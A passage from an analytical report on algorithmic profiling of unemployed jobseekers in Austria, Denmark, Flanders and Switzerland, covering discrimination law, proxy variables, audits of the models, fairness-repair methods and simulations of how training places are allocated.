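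The third premise depends on how far advisers relied on the score, since AMS left the final decision to them. The real disagreement between the two sides is over the fourth. The deduction helps the woman whose chance falls from 67 to 64 per cent, because she moves from group A to group B, where she gets more counselling and access to longer courses. At the lower cut-off it could do harm. If the long-term equation had the same weight for women, a woman with a 27 per cent chance would fall to 24 per cent and move from group B to group C. She would gain the option of more intensive counselling but could lose access to skilled-trade training. Nobody outside the service could check how often this would happen, because AMS released only two of the 96 models, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Austria's employment agency rolls out discriminatory algorithm, sees no problem*. When epicenter.works asked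 for the weights in the long-term model, AMS answered that documenting the remaining models would cost about 4,500 euros.

The head of AMS, Johannes Kopf, replied to critics that the service was committed to spending half of its resources on women and that few women were in group C. However, the letter to the ombud promised that women would still get more than their proportional share, but not necessarily half, because the minister had changed the targets. Women were underrepresented in group C among all the unemployed, but newly registered women with complete records were slightly more likely than men to be in it. The bonus for women in long spells would explain the difference.

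The argument is stronger for other groups. Older people were overrepresented in group C and underrepresented in both other groups, and AMS described a similar pattern for refugees. The deduction for being 50 or over was five times the deduction for being a woman. AMS had set aside money only for older and disabled jobseekers, which gave them some protection. Refugees were no longer a priority group under the minister's targets, so they had less protection.

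### Several disadvantages at once

Paola Lopez, a doctoral candidate in mathematics at the University of Vienna, examined the published evidence in 2019 and drew attention to people with several disadvantages. The equation gives the reference man a 52 per cent chance. Being a woman would alone lower it to 49 per cent, being over 50 to 35 per cent, and having a health impairment to 36 per cent. A woman over 50 from outside the EU with a health impairment and care duties has a 17 per cent chance.

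Apart from care duties, the model gives each trait the same weight whoever has it and adds no further weight for combinations, which assumes that the effects of the traits add up. If employers who would hire an older man or a younger woman turn away older women, an older woman's true chance is lower than the model's estimate. If her disadvantages overlap, because one employer rejects her for several reasons at once, her true chance is higher than the estimate. An audit that compares all women with all men, and all older people with all younger people, could miss both errors.

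AMS told the ombud that it had ruled out such distortions and compared predictions with outcomes in each of the 29,000 combinations of traits that occurred. That is the right check, but the roughly 440,000 cases with complete records would average only 15 per combination. In a group of ten, one person's success or failure changes the observed rate by ten percentage points, so predictions for rare combinations could be badly wrong without anyone noticing.

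### What EU equality law would ask

Under EU law, direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected characteristic. Indirect discrimination arises when an apparently neutral rule puts people with that characteristic at a particular disadvantage. A service can defend such a rule by showing that it is an appropriate and necessary means to a legitimate aim, a defence known as objective justification. The law allows only narrow exceptions for direct discrimination by sex or ethnic origin, but states may justify even direct distinctions by age on grounds of employment policy.

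The woman at 64 per cent and the man at 67 differ only in sex, so the model treats them differently because of sex. If group B brings her more help, it is hard to call this less favourable treatment. The man has the stronger complaint, since he gets less counselling and no long course because he is a man. The service could answer that this is positive action, meaning a specific advantage that prevents or compensates for a disadvantage linked to a protected characteristic. The Court of Justice of the EU has accepted such measures. In Badeck (2000), it allowed the German state of Hesse to reserve at least half of certain training places for women. But the Austrian developers took the weight from the data rather than choosing it to compensate women, and the deduction that gives one woman a course could also deny a course to another.

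The woman whose score drops from 27 to 24 per cent has a stronger claim of direct discrimination if she loses access to training that an otherwise identical man would keep. The accuracy of the statistics might not be a valid defence for the service. In the Test-Achats case of 2011, the Court of Justice struck down an exemption that had let insurers set different premiums for men and women based on accurate data.

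AMS saw a risk of indirect discrimination only in access to programmes. It considered this justified because Austrian law requires it to spend money effectively as well as to promote equal opportunities. It is doubtful that the discrimination was indirect, because indirect discrimination results from a neutral criterion and the model used sex itself as an input. The defence would fit better if AMS had removed sex and kept the deduction for having worked less than 75 per cent of the past four years. More women than men would probably lose points for career breaks, so AMS would have to justify the rule. Effective spending is a legitimate aim, but AMS would also have to show that the means are appropriate. This would require evidence that skilled-trade training does little for people with low scores, which their chances of finding work do not provide. AMS would also have to explain why an adviser's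 individual judgement could not achieve the same aim.

Citizenship falls under different rules. AMS noted that equality law protects ethnic origin, not citizenship, and maintained that its three broad citizenship groups revealed nothing about origin, even indirectly. The legal distinction is correct, but the factual claim is implausible, since most citizens of non-EU countries are presumably not of Austrian origin. Free movement rules require employment offices to give citizens of other EU states the same assistance as nationals. The bonus of 0.16 for these citizens would raise a 64 per cent chance to 68 per cent and move them from group B to group A, where they would get less help than an Austrian with the same record. Eurofound's *Austrian Court (BVwG) rules Public Employment Service (AMS) Algorithm Complies with GDPR* (2025) records that the 2025 judgment on AMAS concerned data protection,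 so it did not decide any of these points.

### Deleting the protected characteristics

In Flanders, VDAB dropped origin and disability from its model, whereas the Danish model used origin. Desiere and Struyven expected this to change little, because other variables carry much of the same information. Nearly 80 per cent of jobseekers of foreign origin report a native language other than Dutch, compared with 15 per cent of other jobseekers.

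The study's figures imply that about 22 per cent of jobseekers were of foreign origin, including about 60 per cent of those whose native language was not Dutch and about 7 per cent of native Dutch speakers. A model that cannot use origin can therefore recover part of that information by giving language more weight.

Suppose that foreign origin lowers a person's chance of work by 10 percentage points and a native language other than Dutch lowers it by 5. If a statistician refits a simple linear model without origin, the language penalty roughly doubles.

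| Origin and native language | Change in chance, origin included | Change in chance, origin deleted |
|---|---|---|
| Belgian, Dutch | 0 | −1 |
| Belgian, other | −5 | −11 |
| Foreign, Dutch | −10 | −1 |
| Foreign, other | −15 | −11 |

The average gap between the two origin groups shrinks from 13 points to 7, so language alone preserves about half of it. Earlier unemployment, education and preferred jobs would preserve more, so Desiere and Struyven's expectation is reasonable. The German evidence supports it, since gradient boosting put far fewer non-Germans than Germans in the top 25 per cent without using nationality.

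Deletion also makes some predictions worse. In the example, a French-speaking Belgian now receives a penalty that reflects the disadvantage of people of foreign origin. A native Dutch speaker whose parents came from Morocco appears to face almost no disadvantage, although employers still reject applicants with foreign names. If a high risk score brings early help, the Dutch speaker loses it. Deleting sex from AMAS would have a similar effect. Some women's scores would rise above 66 per cent although their real chances had not changed, and they would move to the group with the least support. Care duties could also still reveal the sex of many women, because the model counted them for women only.

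Removing a proxy for origin is harder to justify than removing origin itself, because the proxy may matter in its own right. Someone who speaks little Dutch may need a course, and a service that ignores language cannot offer one. VDAB could reduce the problem by recording how well people speak Dutch instead of which language they learned first. Its data would then distinguish a doctor who grew up speaking Arabic and now works in fluent Dutch from someone who has just started learning the language.

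As a statistical alternative, Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed in 2011 that developers keep the protected characteristic when they estimate the weights, then give everyone its average value when they calculate scores. In the Flemish example, the penalty for language would stay at 5 points and everyone would lose the same 2 points for origin, so language would no longer stand in for origin. The predictions would still be too optimistic for people whose origin makes it harder to find work, so the method suits a service that wants equal treatment more than one that wants to direct extra help to those people.

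An auditor needs data on attributes such as origin even if the model does not use them. Without this data, the service cannot tell whether the model makes more mistakes about people of foreign origin. Desiere and Struyven could compare how often a model wrongly flagged people of different origins only because they knew each person's origin. A service can store such data separately from the model and let only auditors use it.

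The auditor also needs the outcomes of everyone the model scored. Holl and colleagues report that 80 per cent of both men and women in group A passed the short-term test, but these figures leave out the people in group B who would also have passed. AMS declined to report errors for group B, arguing that the model made no prediction about it. Yet keeping someone out of group A has consequences, and errors in doing so could differ by sex even if the success rates within group A are identical.

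AMS can no longer supply the missing figures. It had to delete everything connected with AMAS in autumn 2020 after the data protection authority's decision, according to VOL.AT's *Court Sides with AMS on Algorithm*. To test the model, researchers have to rebuild it from the published equation and apply it to other employment records.

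## What audits of the Danish and Austrian models found

Auditors of the Austrian and Danish models had different material, so they could answer different questions. Researchers first studied the Austrian model, AMAS, through the documents that AMS and its developers had published, and later rebuilt part of the model and tested it on real jobseekers. In Denmark, researchers examined the employment agency's model in dialogue with the agency and compared its documentation with its code.

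### What an auditor can see

*Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), a guide to checking the systems that select content on online platforms, separates audits of documents from audits of code and data. Documents show which data a service claims to use and what it has disclosed about its results. They cannot prove that the running model matches its description, but they may be enough for a legal challenge. In its complaint *Klage til Ligebehandlingsnævnet* (2020), Denmark's national human rights institution, Institut for Menneskerettigheder, used the employment agency's own guidance to contest the criterion "non-Western origin".

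Code shows how the model processes the data, including mistakes such as ignoring certain entries. According to the guide, owners often treat code as a trade secret and change it frequently, and code alone doesn't reveal the effects of using a system. A formula that contains no error may still be wrong about women more often than about men, and an auditor has to compare predictions with outcomes to find out.

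*Problematic Machine Behavior* (2021), a review of 62 audits, describes methods that need no access to a system's code, such as using programs that pose as users. Such programs would be hard to use on an employment service's model, because it draws on the official records of real people.

| The auditor has | The audit can establish | The audit cannot establish |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Stated inputs and aims, published results, contradictions | Whether the running model matches the description |
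| Code | Which data the model uses, and how | Whether it makes more errors about one group |
| Predictions and outcomes | Error rates in each group | What would have happened without support |

An audit of outcomes needs records of sex and origin, which may be incomplete. *Applied and Filtered* reports that in the Barcelona employment agency's data, 24 per cent of records lacked the person's sex and 14.5 per cent lacked the country of origin. If recent migrants are more likely to have gaps in their records, the audit will cover too few of the people whose outcomes most need checking.

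### The documents on AMAS

*Algorithmic Profiling of Job Seekers in Austria* is an audit of documents. Doris Allhutter and four colleagues collected material from December 2017 to August 2019 and analysed eight documents closely. These included two papers by the developers, reports by the Court of Auditors and the Ombudsman, a ministry policy paper, and AMS's answers to the ombud for equal treatment and to epicenter.works. The researchers looked for technical details and for how each document described unemployment and justified the system. They could not observe the system in normal use because AMS had not yet decided how advisers would work with it.

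Their most useful technical finding is that the developers' published success rates for groups A and C give only precision, the share of people placed in a group who turned out to belong there. Precision ranged from 80 to 84 per cent for group A and from 81 to 91 per cent for group C. These figures covered nine selected populations, and none of them was newly registered people with a migration background, for whom AMS had a separate version of the model.

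The researchers show that classifications with the same precision can differ in overall accuracy. They compare two in which 80 per cent of the people placed in group A find work, but whose overall accuracies are 88 and 76 per cent. Suppose that 30 out of 100 jobseekers will soon find work. One classification puts 30 people in group A, of whom 24 find work, and leaves out six others who also do. The other puts only ten people in group A, of whom eight find work, and leaves out 22 others who also do. The figure listed as Austria's accuracy in the OECD's comparison could be precision.

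The documents also conflict on how the cut-offs were chosen. The developers wrote in their first paper that they chose the cut-offs to maximise the share of correct predictions among people who found work plus the share among those who did not. AMS later told the ombud that it had set them so that doubtful cases would fall into group B, where people kept access to the full range of support. The later account is more favourable to jobseekers, but an outsider could not tell which account was correct.

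Several variables in the Austrian model were vague or crude. The documents did not define "health impairment", "care duties" or "migration background". The model measured the regional labour market by comparing how many people registered at the local AMS office with how many left for work. It used the office for a person's home address, even if they were looking for work elsewhere. In a city such as Vienna, this could make the district a proxy for poverty or ethnic origin. The published equation shows how much weight the variable has, but an auditor would need data on residents' origin to test whether it acts as a proxy.

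Allhutter and colleagues also criticise AMAS more broadly for presenting unemployment as a property of the individual. Austrian law let AMS collect data on employers' hiring behaviour, but the model did not use any. Jobseekers could change few of the inputs, and could not change their age or past unemployment. This criticism describes the model fairly but is a weaker objection to it, because a service deciding who gets a course needs information about each person, and it could act on employers' prejudice separately.

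The researchers also warned of a feedback loop. If people in group C get less effective support, fewer of them find work, and when AMS updates the model with these results, similar people get even lower scores. In Flanders, people with a low chance of work get more support, so retraining the model eventually corrects scores that are too low. In Austria, a low score could cut people off from some programmes, so retraining could reinforce the error. AMS would also have had a reason not to help people in group C find work, because doing so would have made its predictions for them less precise. The documents make the risk plausible, but they contain no data that could show it happening.

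### The code of the Danish model

The Danish Agency for Labour Market and Recruitment (STAR) ran a model for people claiming unemployment insurance. Harmon, Mahlstedt and Rasmussen (2024), in *Job Search, Overoptimism and Statistical Profiling*, describe the first version, which STAR used from July 2015 to August 2017. It was a single decision tree that predicted unemployment of 26 weeks or more. Its inputs included age, ethnicity, education, previous industry, employment history and past benefits. STAR later revised the model and stopped using it in March 2022.

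A person can follow a tree like this by hand. The researchers found that its questions about factors other than age divided jobseekers into 27 subgroups, and that in 19 of these the result then depended on age. For example, the tree flagged people with an education in health and no work in the previous year only if they were over 29. People who had worked in public administration during the past year and had claimed no unemployment benefits for five years were flagged only if they were over 56.

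Harmon and colleagues had the tree and the official registers but could not reproduce every classification. The agency had updated some of its data after the tree had used them, which put a few people in the wrong subgroup. An auditor therefore needs both the code and a copy of the data as they stood on the day of the prediction.

Seidelin, Moreau and colleagues (2022), in *Auditing Risk Prediction of Long-Term Unemployment*, audited STAR's model in dialogue with the agency. This is called a cooperative audit. They report four findings:

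- The formal documentation differed from the code used to tune the model.
- The model relied on jobseekers' own estimates of how long they would need to find a job.
- It used "origin" to make its predictions.
- The documentation did not consider the implications of using personal characteristics to predict employment.

Tuning means choosing a model's settings, such as the number of questions allowed in a decision tree. A mismatch between the documentation and the tuning code could be a harmless clerical error, or it could change who is flagged. The German studies showed that two models with similar accuracy may flag quite different people, so an outsider who rebuilt the model from its documentation might check the wrong one. Reading the documentation alone would not have revealed the mismatch.

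The reliance on jobseekers' own estimates is harder to judge. Harmon and colleagues describe the question about expected job search as separate from those that fed the 2015 tree, so the estimate was probably added in the revision. Such estimates can be informative, because people know things about their prospects that no register contains, but they are often too optimistic. Among people up to about three years below the ages at which the first model would have flagged them, 2 per cent expected to need more than six months to find a job, but 40 per cent needed that long.

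A model could allow for optimism that all jobseekers shared equally, but problems arise if one group is more confident than another with the same real chances. For example, young men might expect to find a job within two months, while older women with equally good prospects expect to need five. A model that gives these answers a lot of weight would underestimate the men's risk and miss more of the men who needed help. Checking for this requires the answers, predictions and outcomes for each group.

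STAR had been open about using origin. Its description of the version for young people lists age, origin and unemployment history among the register data. The audit confirmed that the model used origin to determine its predictions and found that the documentation did not discuss the consequences. None of the four findings shows whether the model was wrong more often about people of foreign origin.

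The Danish model ran only for people who filled in a voluntary online questionnaire, and about 40 per cent of the newly unemployed did so during the first version's use. People who read little Danish may have been less likely to answer. If so, error rates among those who answered would not describe the whole group.

Flügge, Møller and colleagues (2022), in *Algoritmer til beslutningsstøtte i det offentlige*, studied ASTA, a separate commercial tool that the municipality of Lyngby-Taarbæk was trying out. They published its 50 variables, which included sex, whether the person was a Nordic citizen, the longitude of their home, and whether the word "interpreter" or something similar appeared in the caseworkers' notes. The last is an obvious possible proxy for origin, but the list contains no weights, so only the code or outcomes could show whether it worked as one. Schultz, the company that developed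 ASTA, was already preparing a version with about 30 variables.

Interviews with caseworkers showed that ASTA often assessed jobseekers on a task they did not yet know they had, a problem an auditor could easily miss in the code. The tool counted how often a person had updated the online log of their job applications, and it calculated a new score in each of the first four weeks. Jobseekers often learned about the log only after a couple of weeks, at a meeting with their unemployment insurance fund. People who had been unemployed before would presumably have known about it, so counting updates may have put newcomers at a disadvantage.

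### Testing AMAS on young people in Vienna

Neither the documents nor the Danish code could show how often a model was wrong about each group. Achterhold and colleagues investigated this for AMAS using survey data linked to official employment records. The survey covered 1,246 people aged 18 to 28 who had registered as jobseekers in Vienna between April and September 2014. They selected the 678 people under 25 because AMS had a separate version of the model for young adults and had published its weights. They trained other models on data from 70 per cent of these people and kept the remaining 30 per cent, about 203 people, for testing.

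Only the short-term test applied, because nobody under 25 could fall into group C. The model could therefore place people only in group A or group B, and this report describes those in group B as flagged. "Found work" below means passing the 90-day test, so a person who worked only 80 days counts as having stayed unemployed.

In the paper, "false positives" are the people the model missed and "false negatives" are the people it wrongly flagged, the reverse of how this report uses the terms. The paper's "recall" is the share of job-finders whom the model put in group A, so a recall of 15 per cent means the model wrongly flagged 85 per cent of them.

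The rebuilt model classified 67 per cent of people correctly. Only half of those it put in group A found work, compared with 73 per cent in the AMAS documentation. The test set contained only about 20 people in group A, so this shortfall could have been chance, but the result was similar when the researchers used all 678 people. A likely reason is that only about a third of the sample passed the 90-day test for finding work. The lower that share is, the larger the proportion of people in group A who are wrongly placed there.

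The model was 67 per cent accurate, no better than flagging everybody would have been, because about two thirds of the test set stayed unemployed. It wrongly flagged about 58 people who found work and missed about 10 who did not. Wrongly flagging someone is the less harmful error if a flag brings welcome support. The high cut-off helped protect jobseekers from being overlooked, but it also meant that the model barely distinguished between them.

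### Why the model missed more women

The paper reports the differences between women and men and the overall rates, which together imply approximate figures for each sex.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Found work | 39% | 30% |
| Not flagged | 21% | 2% |
| Missed rate | 19% | about 0% |
| Wrongly flagged rate | 75% | 94% |

Women found work more often than men, by 9 percentage points, but the model put them in group A more often by 19 points. Among people who stayed unemployed, the model failed to flag women more often than men, also by 19 points. Among people who found work, it wrongly flagged women less often than men. If being flagged gives access to support, women who needed help were worse off than men who needed it.

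This finding and critics' public objection that AMAS deducted points from women are both correct, because they concern different versions of the model. The weight for women is −0.14 in the equation for people with complete four-year records, but +0.20 in the version for young adults. The positive weight raises a 62 per cent chance to 67 per cent, which is enough to move a woman into group A when an otherwise identical man stays in group B.

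The young adults' version also has a much larger deduction for care duties, 1.05 instead of 0.15, and again applies it only to women. A mother who otherwise resembles the man with a 62 per cent chance would score 41 per cent. The model would therefore rarely put young mothers in group A, and the women it missed were probably nearly all childless. An audit that compares all women with all men averages mothers and childless women together, and would not reveal whether the deduction for mothers was too large.

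The weight for sex is too small to explain the whole gap, because it matters only for people whose score would otherwise lie within about five points of the cut-off. Differences in education and other variables must account for much of the rest. Achterhold and colleagues also trained an ordinary logistic regression on the Viennese data, and its gap was even larger, with women put in group A more often than men by 30 percentage points. Young women in Vienna did find work more often than young men, and a high cut-off turned this moderate difference into a large difference in group assignment, as it did for Germans and non-Germans in the German data.

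The researchers suggest caution about women's better results because women may have taken more short-term jobs, which count as a success if they last 90 days. If this happened often, more women were missed than the audit could show.

### Methods for reducing the gap

Achterhold and colleagues tested four ways to make the predictions more equal for women and men. Three change how a model is trained, so they could apply them only to their own regression. The fourth changes the finished predictions, so it also works with AMAS.

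**Reweighting** gives some people in the training data more weight than others. Each person's weight is the share of the data that people of the same sex and outcome would make up if sex and outcome were unrelated, divided by their actual share. Women were 40.3 per cent of the training data and 34 per cent of all people found work, so women who found work would be expected to make up 13.7 per cent. They actually made up 16.2 per cent, so each gets a weight of 0.85. Each man who found work gets a weight of 1.15. In the weighted data, women and men find work equally often, so a new model trained on it is less likely to link sex with finding work.

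Learned representations replace each person's details with a description that hides their sex. The method creates a few typical profiles, five in this study, and describes everyone by how closely they resemble each one. It adjusts the profiles to meet three aims: spreading women and men equally across them, keeping them predictive of work, and preserving as much of the original information as possible. The researchers gave the first aim twice the weight of the second and twenty times the weight of the third, then trained a regression on the new descriptions.

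**Constrained regression** builds the fairness requirement into training. An ordinary regression finds the weights that best fit past outcomes. The constrained version is limited to weights that leave little connection between a person's sex and how far they score above or below the cut-off, even if other weights would fit better.

**Group-specific adjustment** leaves the model unchanged and alters some of its results so that error rates are equal for women and men. The paper describes this as using a different cut-off for each sex, but the version in its appendix starts from the model's yes-or-no answers, without the scores behind them. That version can equalise the rates only by changing some answers within each group at random, so two women with identical records could get different results.

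The table gives the outcomes in the terms used here. The last two columns show the rate for women minus the rate for men, in percentage points.

| Model | Correctly classified | Group A who found work | Wrongly flagged rate | Missed rate | Gap in share not flagged | Gap in missed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AMAS | 67% | 50% | 85% | 7% | 19 | 19 |
| AMAS, adjusted by sex | 64% | 38% | 87% | 11% | 2 | 4 |
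| New regression | 69% | 55% | 69% | 13% | 30 | 23 |
| Reweighted | 66% | 48% | 78% | 11% | 10 | 9 |
| Learned representations | 64% | 43% | 71% | 19% | 9 | 6 |
| Constrained | 66% | 49% | 76% | 13% | 12 | 0 |
| New regression, adjusted by sex | 65% | 45% | 72% | 17% | 3 | 3 |

All but one of the methods reduced both gaps. Adjustment by sex came closest to equality overall, but only constrained regression fully equalised the missed rates. The method that had no effect changes only the results of people close to the 66 per cent cut-off, and too few people were near it.

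### The cost of reducing the gap

Achterhold and colleagues conclude that most of these methods improved fairness without compromising performance, mainly because accuracy fell by only three to five points. But accuracy is a weak test here, since flagging everyone would have matched the accuracy of the original AMAS, with a missed rate of zero for both sexes and no gap on any measure. By this standard, abandoning AMAS and giving everyone access to support would also have improved fairness without compromising performance.

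Other measures show a clearer decline in performance. When the researchers adjusted AMAS by sex, the gap in the share not flagged fell from 19 percentage points to 2, but the share of group A who found work fell from 50 to 38 per cent. Choosing group A at random would have given about 33 per cent. The adjusted model put 13 per cent of those who found work and 11 per cent of those who stayed unemployed in group A, so its classification was a poor guide to who needed help.

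The adjusted model's predictions contained almost no information about the outcome, which also explains how it could come close to both statistical parity and equal error rates. These normally conflict when base rates differ. The researchers take the improvement on both measures as encouraging, but it is partly a result of the model's loss of predictive power.

The paper's figures imply that the original model missed about ten women and probably no men in the test set, while the adjusted model missed about seven women and eight men. The adjustment achieved equality mostly by treating men worse, since about three more women who needed support would have had access to it and about eight men would have lost theirs. A service that adjusted results in this way would also be using a person's sex to decide on support, which would raise the same questions about direct discrimination as the original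 AMAS weights.

The results for the new regression are more encouraging. Constrained training kept the overall missed rate at 13 per cent and divided the errors equally, with roughly seven fewer missed women and seven more missed men. However, the model ranked only 56 per cent of pairs of people correctly, compared with 64 per cent for the ordinary regression and 50 per cent for random guessing. The weaker ranking matters to any service that wants to use the scores at a different cut-off.

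Reweighting offers the best support for the claim that a model can be made fairer with few drawbacks. It cut the gap in missed rates from 23 points to 9 and lowered the overall missed rate from 13 to 11 per cent. Its ranking was only slightly worse, at 63 per cent. However, the wrongly flagged rate rose from 69 to 78 per cent, so the service would have needed support places for about nine more people out of 203. That seems acceptable if the support is voluntary and the service can afford it. If courses were compulsory, the change would burden more people who were about to find work anyway.

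Achterhold and colleagues acknowledge that such methods have failed elsewhere and that results depend heavily on the setting. They also could not tell which people's results the methods had changed, or why. An employment service would struggle to defend such a method to a jobseeker who lost priority because of it.

### Applying the results beyond Vienna

The small test set makes the size of every gap uncertain. About 50 women in it stayed unemployed, and the model missed 19 per cent of them, a figure that chance could easily move by 11 points in either direction. It is more certain that the model missed women at a higher rate than men, since it seems to have missed no men. The differences between the repair methods often involve only a handful of people, too few to rank the methods reliably.

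The young adults' version of AMAS is also a poor guide to the versions for other people. Its weight for women has the opposite sign, its deduction for care duties is much larger, and it has no published weight for citizenship. The study compared only women and men and included nobody over 24, so it cannot show how AMAS treated older jobseekers or refugees, the groups that AMS expected to be in group C more often.

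The rebuilt model was an approximation even for young people. The published regression is only a representation of AMAS's procedure, which sorted people into categories and has never been fully disclosed. Some inputs came from the survey instead of AMS's records. The researchers counted people as having a health impairment if they reported that a health problem limited their daily life, and women as having care duties if they had a child. AMS may have recorded fewer people with impairments and fewer women with care duties, and a person with a minor health problem would then score lower in the rebuilt model than in the real one.

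Caseworkers decided who got support in 2014, and this affected who found work in the following seven months. If they sent more young men than young women on long courses, for example, men would look harder to place than they were. The researchers repeated the performance test without the 187 people who had taken part in an AMS programme during the previous four years. The model's ranking improved slightly, from 65 to 68 per cent, while its accuracy fell to 62 per cent. This check addresses earlier programmes but not support during the seven months in which the outcome was measured.

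Achterhold and colleagues reject as unethical the idea of withholding support to collect data. That objection is weaker against a lottery for scarce places, since some applicants will go without anyway.

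## From fair predictions to a fair distribution of support

When Achterhold and colleagues adjusted the Austrian model to treat women and men equally, they helped some women who needed support but disadvantaged a larger number of men. It is impossible to tell from the data whether this trade-off was worthwhile, because nobody knows how much any of these people would have gained from a course. Other researchers therefore estimate what happens to people once a service acts on its predictions, rather than counting errors.

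### Predictions and decisions

Kuppler, Kern and colleagues (2022), in *From fair predictions to just decisions?*, call a prediction fair if its errors do not depend systematically on who the person is, and call a rule for turning predictions into decisions just if it follows a well-justified principle for distributing benefits and burdens. A bank that lends to the people most likely to repay may be following a just rule, yet treat women unfairly because its model underestimates how often they repay. An employment service could make the opposite mistake by predicting everyone's risk equally well and then refusing courses to those who need them most.

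This separation supports the suggestion from the German research that services should correct for disadvantage when they allocate support, not in the predictions. No model of long-term unemployment could fully meet the standard for fair predictions, which requires errors to be unrelated even to traits that nobody records. For example, if motivated people find work sooner and the register contains nothing about motivation, any model will overestimate their risk.

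Zezulka and Genin (2024), in *From the Fair Distribution of Predictions*, go further and argue that it often makes no sense to call a prediction fair or unfair without considering the policy that uses it. They contrast two policies based on the same risk score. "Doves" give training to the people at highest risk, while "hawks" withhold it from them as hopeless cases. Suppose that a woman's true risk is 75 per cent, her score is 60 per cent and the cut-off is 70 per cent. The error would deny her training under the dovish policy but get her a place under the hawkish one.

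VDAB contacts people with poor prospects first, which is close to the dovish policy. The Austrian plan had a hawkish element, although people in group C would have kept access to most programmes.

Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, also hold that fairness concerns the consequences of decisions for people's lives. *On the Site of Predictive Justice* argues instead that models have their own standard of justice, which engineers are responsible for meeting. The nurse with fifteen years' experience abroad gives this view some support. If developers do not bother to collect foreign work histories, the model has less information about migrants than about others, and one can reasonably blame the developers before anyone has chosen a policy. But who is harmed, and how badly, still depends on what the service does with the score.

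### Three principles and three jobseekers

Suppose an employment service has three candidates for one place on a training course, and somehow knows each person's risk of long-term unemployment with and without the course.

| | Emma | Farid | Greta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk without the course | 30% | 60% | 85% |
| Risk with the course | 25% | 40% | 75% |
| Reduction in percentage points | 5 | 20 | 10 |

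Under equal shares, everyone should get the same amount of training. Kuppler and colleagues recommend a lottery when a good cannot be divided, as with this single place, so each person would have a one-in-three chance. Under priority to the worst-off, Greta gets the place. Training Farid has the greatest total effect, lowering the expected number of long-term unemployed among the three from 1.75 to 1.55. Training Greta lowers it to 1.65, and the lottery lowers it to 1.63 on average.

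Equality can also mean equal outcomes instead of equal access. Training Greta narrows the gap between the highest and lowest risk from 55 points to 45, while training Farid leaves it at 55. Kuppler and colleagues also discuss desert, which might favour the person who has searched hardest for work, but it is difficult to establish how far people are responsible for being unemployed. They expect the service, politicians, jobseekers and the public to choose a principle through argument and bargaining, and do not recommend one for every case.

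A risk score gives a service only the first row of the table. That is enough if the service gives priority to the worst-off, but a service that aims for the greatest total effect needs the third row. Under the hawkish policy, the service simply assumes that people like Greta gain little from support.

Evidence from Austria points against the hawkish assumption. Eppel, Huemer and colleagues (2024), in *Active Labour Market Policies*, evaluated a wide range of Austrian programmes for the long-term unemployed and found that intensive vocational training and employment programmes were the most effective. AMS had planned to limit group C's access to similar programmes, namely job-creation projects and intensive training for skilled trades. Group C is not identical to the long-term unemployed, however, and the limits might still have been defensible because these programmes are expensive.

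### A simulation with Swiss records

Zezulka and Genin tested dovish and hawkish policies on records of people aged 24 to 55 who were registered as unemployed in Switzerland in 2003. They kept only the 64,296 people in the German-speaking cantons and ran the simulation on half of them. They defined long-term unemployment as twelve months without work after the start of a programme, not after registration. By this definition, 41.4 per cent of the simulation group became long-term unemployed. The rate was 43.6 per cent for women and 39.7 per cent for men, a gap of 3.9 percentage points.

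Some people who took no programme had found a job before a caseworker could assign them to one. Including them would make taking no programme look effective, so the researchers estimated when each non-participant would have started a programme and removed those who were already working by then.

Next they estimated each person's risk under seven options: no programme, vocational training, a computer course, a language course, job-search assistance, an employment programme and personality training. Caseworkers had chosen who went where, so a plain comparison of participants with everyone else would be misleading. The researchers used a method called doubly robust estimation, which combines a model of who gets each programme with a model of what happens afterwards. For each person and programme it calculates

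score = predicted risk + (actual outcome − predicted risk) / chance of being sent

and leaves out the second term for people who did not take the programme. Suppose that women of a certain kind have a 25 per cent chance of being sent on a computer course and a predicted risk of 40 per cent after it. One of them takes the course and finds work, so her outcome is 0 and her score is 0.40 − 0.40/0.25 = −1.2. A negative risk means nothing for one person. But dividing by 0.25 lets her stand in for three similar women who were not sent, and the average score across many such women is a sound estimate if either of the two models is correct.

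Vocational training and computer courses each reduced the risk by about 11 percentage points on average, and language courses by about 5. Job-search assistance and employment programmes increased it by 2 to 3 points, perhaps because participants had less time to apply for jobs. The most effective courses were also among the least used. Only 869 of the 32,148 people in the simulation had taken vocational training or a computer course, while 5,868 had received job-search assistance.

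The simulated service ranked people by risk score. The dovish version, modelled on Flanders, served people from highest to lowest risk. The hawkish version, modelled on Austria, first served people between the 30th and 70th percentiles of risk and put everyone else at the end of the queue in random order. This rule was much harsher than the real Austrian plan, which put few newly registered people with complete records in group C. Each person then got either the available programme with the best estimated effect, to represent caseworkers who are very good at choosing programmes, or a random one, to represent caseworkers who are no better than chance.

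The researchers repeated all this with three risk scores. The first came from an ordinary regression. A constraint brought the second close to statistical parity between women and men. The third came close to equal opportunity, which requires equal missed rates but, unlike equal error rates, does not require equal rates of wrongly flagged people. All three classified 64 to 65 per cent of people correctly.

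The table shows long-term unemployment under the ordinary score, and the gap between women and men in percentage points under each score.

| Places | Served first | Programme | Long-term unemployed | Gap, ordinary score | Gap, statistical parity | Gap, equal opportunity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | Highest risk | Best | 38.6% | 3.2 | 3.9 | 4.1 |
| Actual number | Highest risk | Random | 40.0% | 3.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
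| Actual number | Middle risk | Best | 38.6% | 3.4 | 3.8 | 3.9 |
| Actual number | Middle risk | Random | 40.2% | 3.7 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Five times as many | Highest risk | Best | 34.6% | 0.9 | 2.6 | 3.0 |
| Five times as many | Highest risk | Random | 38.3% | 2.2 | 2.9 | 3.1 |
| Five times as many | Middle risk | Best | 34.6% | 1.2 | 2.6 | 2.9 |
| Five times as many | Middle risk | Random | 38.3% | 2.4 | 3.0 | 3.2 |

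Withholding training from the people at highest risk brought no gain in efficiency. When each person was assigned the best programme for them, both policies led to the same overall rate of long-term unemployment, and the dovish one left a slightly smaller gap between women and men. The choice of programme mattered far more than the order in which people received places. Assigning the best programmes lowered long-term unemployment by about 1.5 percentage points with the actual number of places and by 3.7 points with five times as many.

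The gap between foreign and Swiss citizens started much larger, at 15.8 points. It fell to 9.5 points under the dovish policy with the best programmes, and to 4.6 with five times as many places. Some of that fall may not be real, because the starting figure is based on actual outcomes, while the simulated figures are averages of predicted risks, which tend to differ less between groups than real outcomes do. Comparisons between two simulated policies are therefore more reliable than comparisons with the starting point.

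### Why equal predictions kept the gap open

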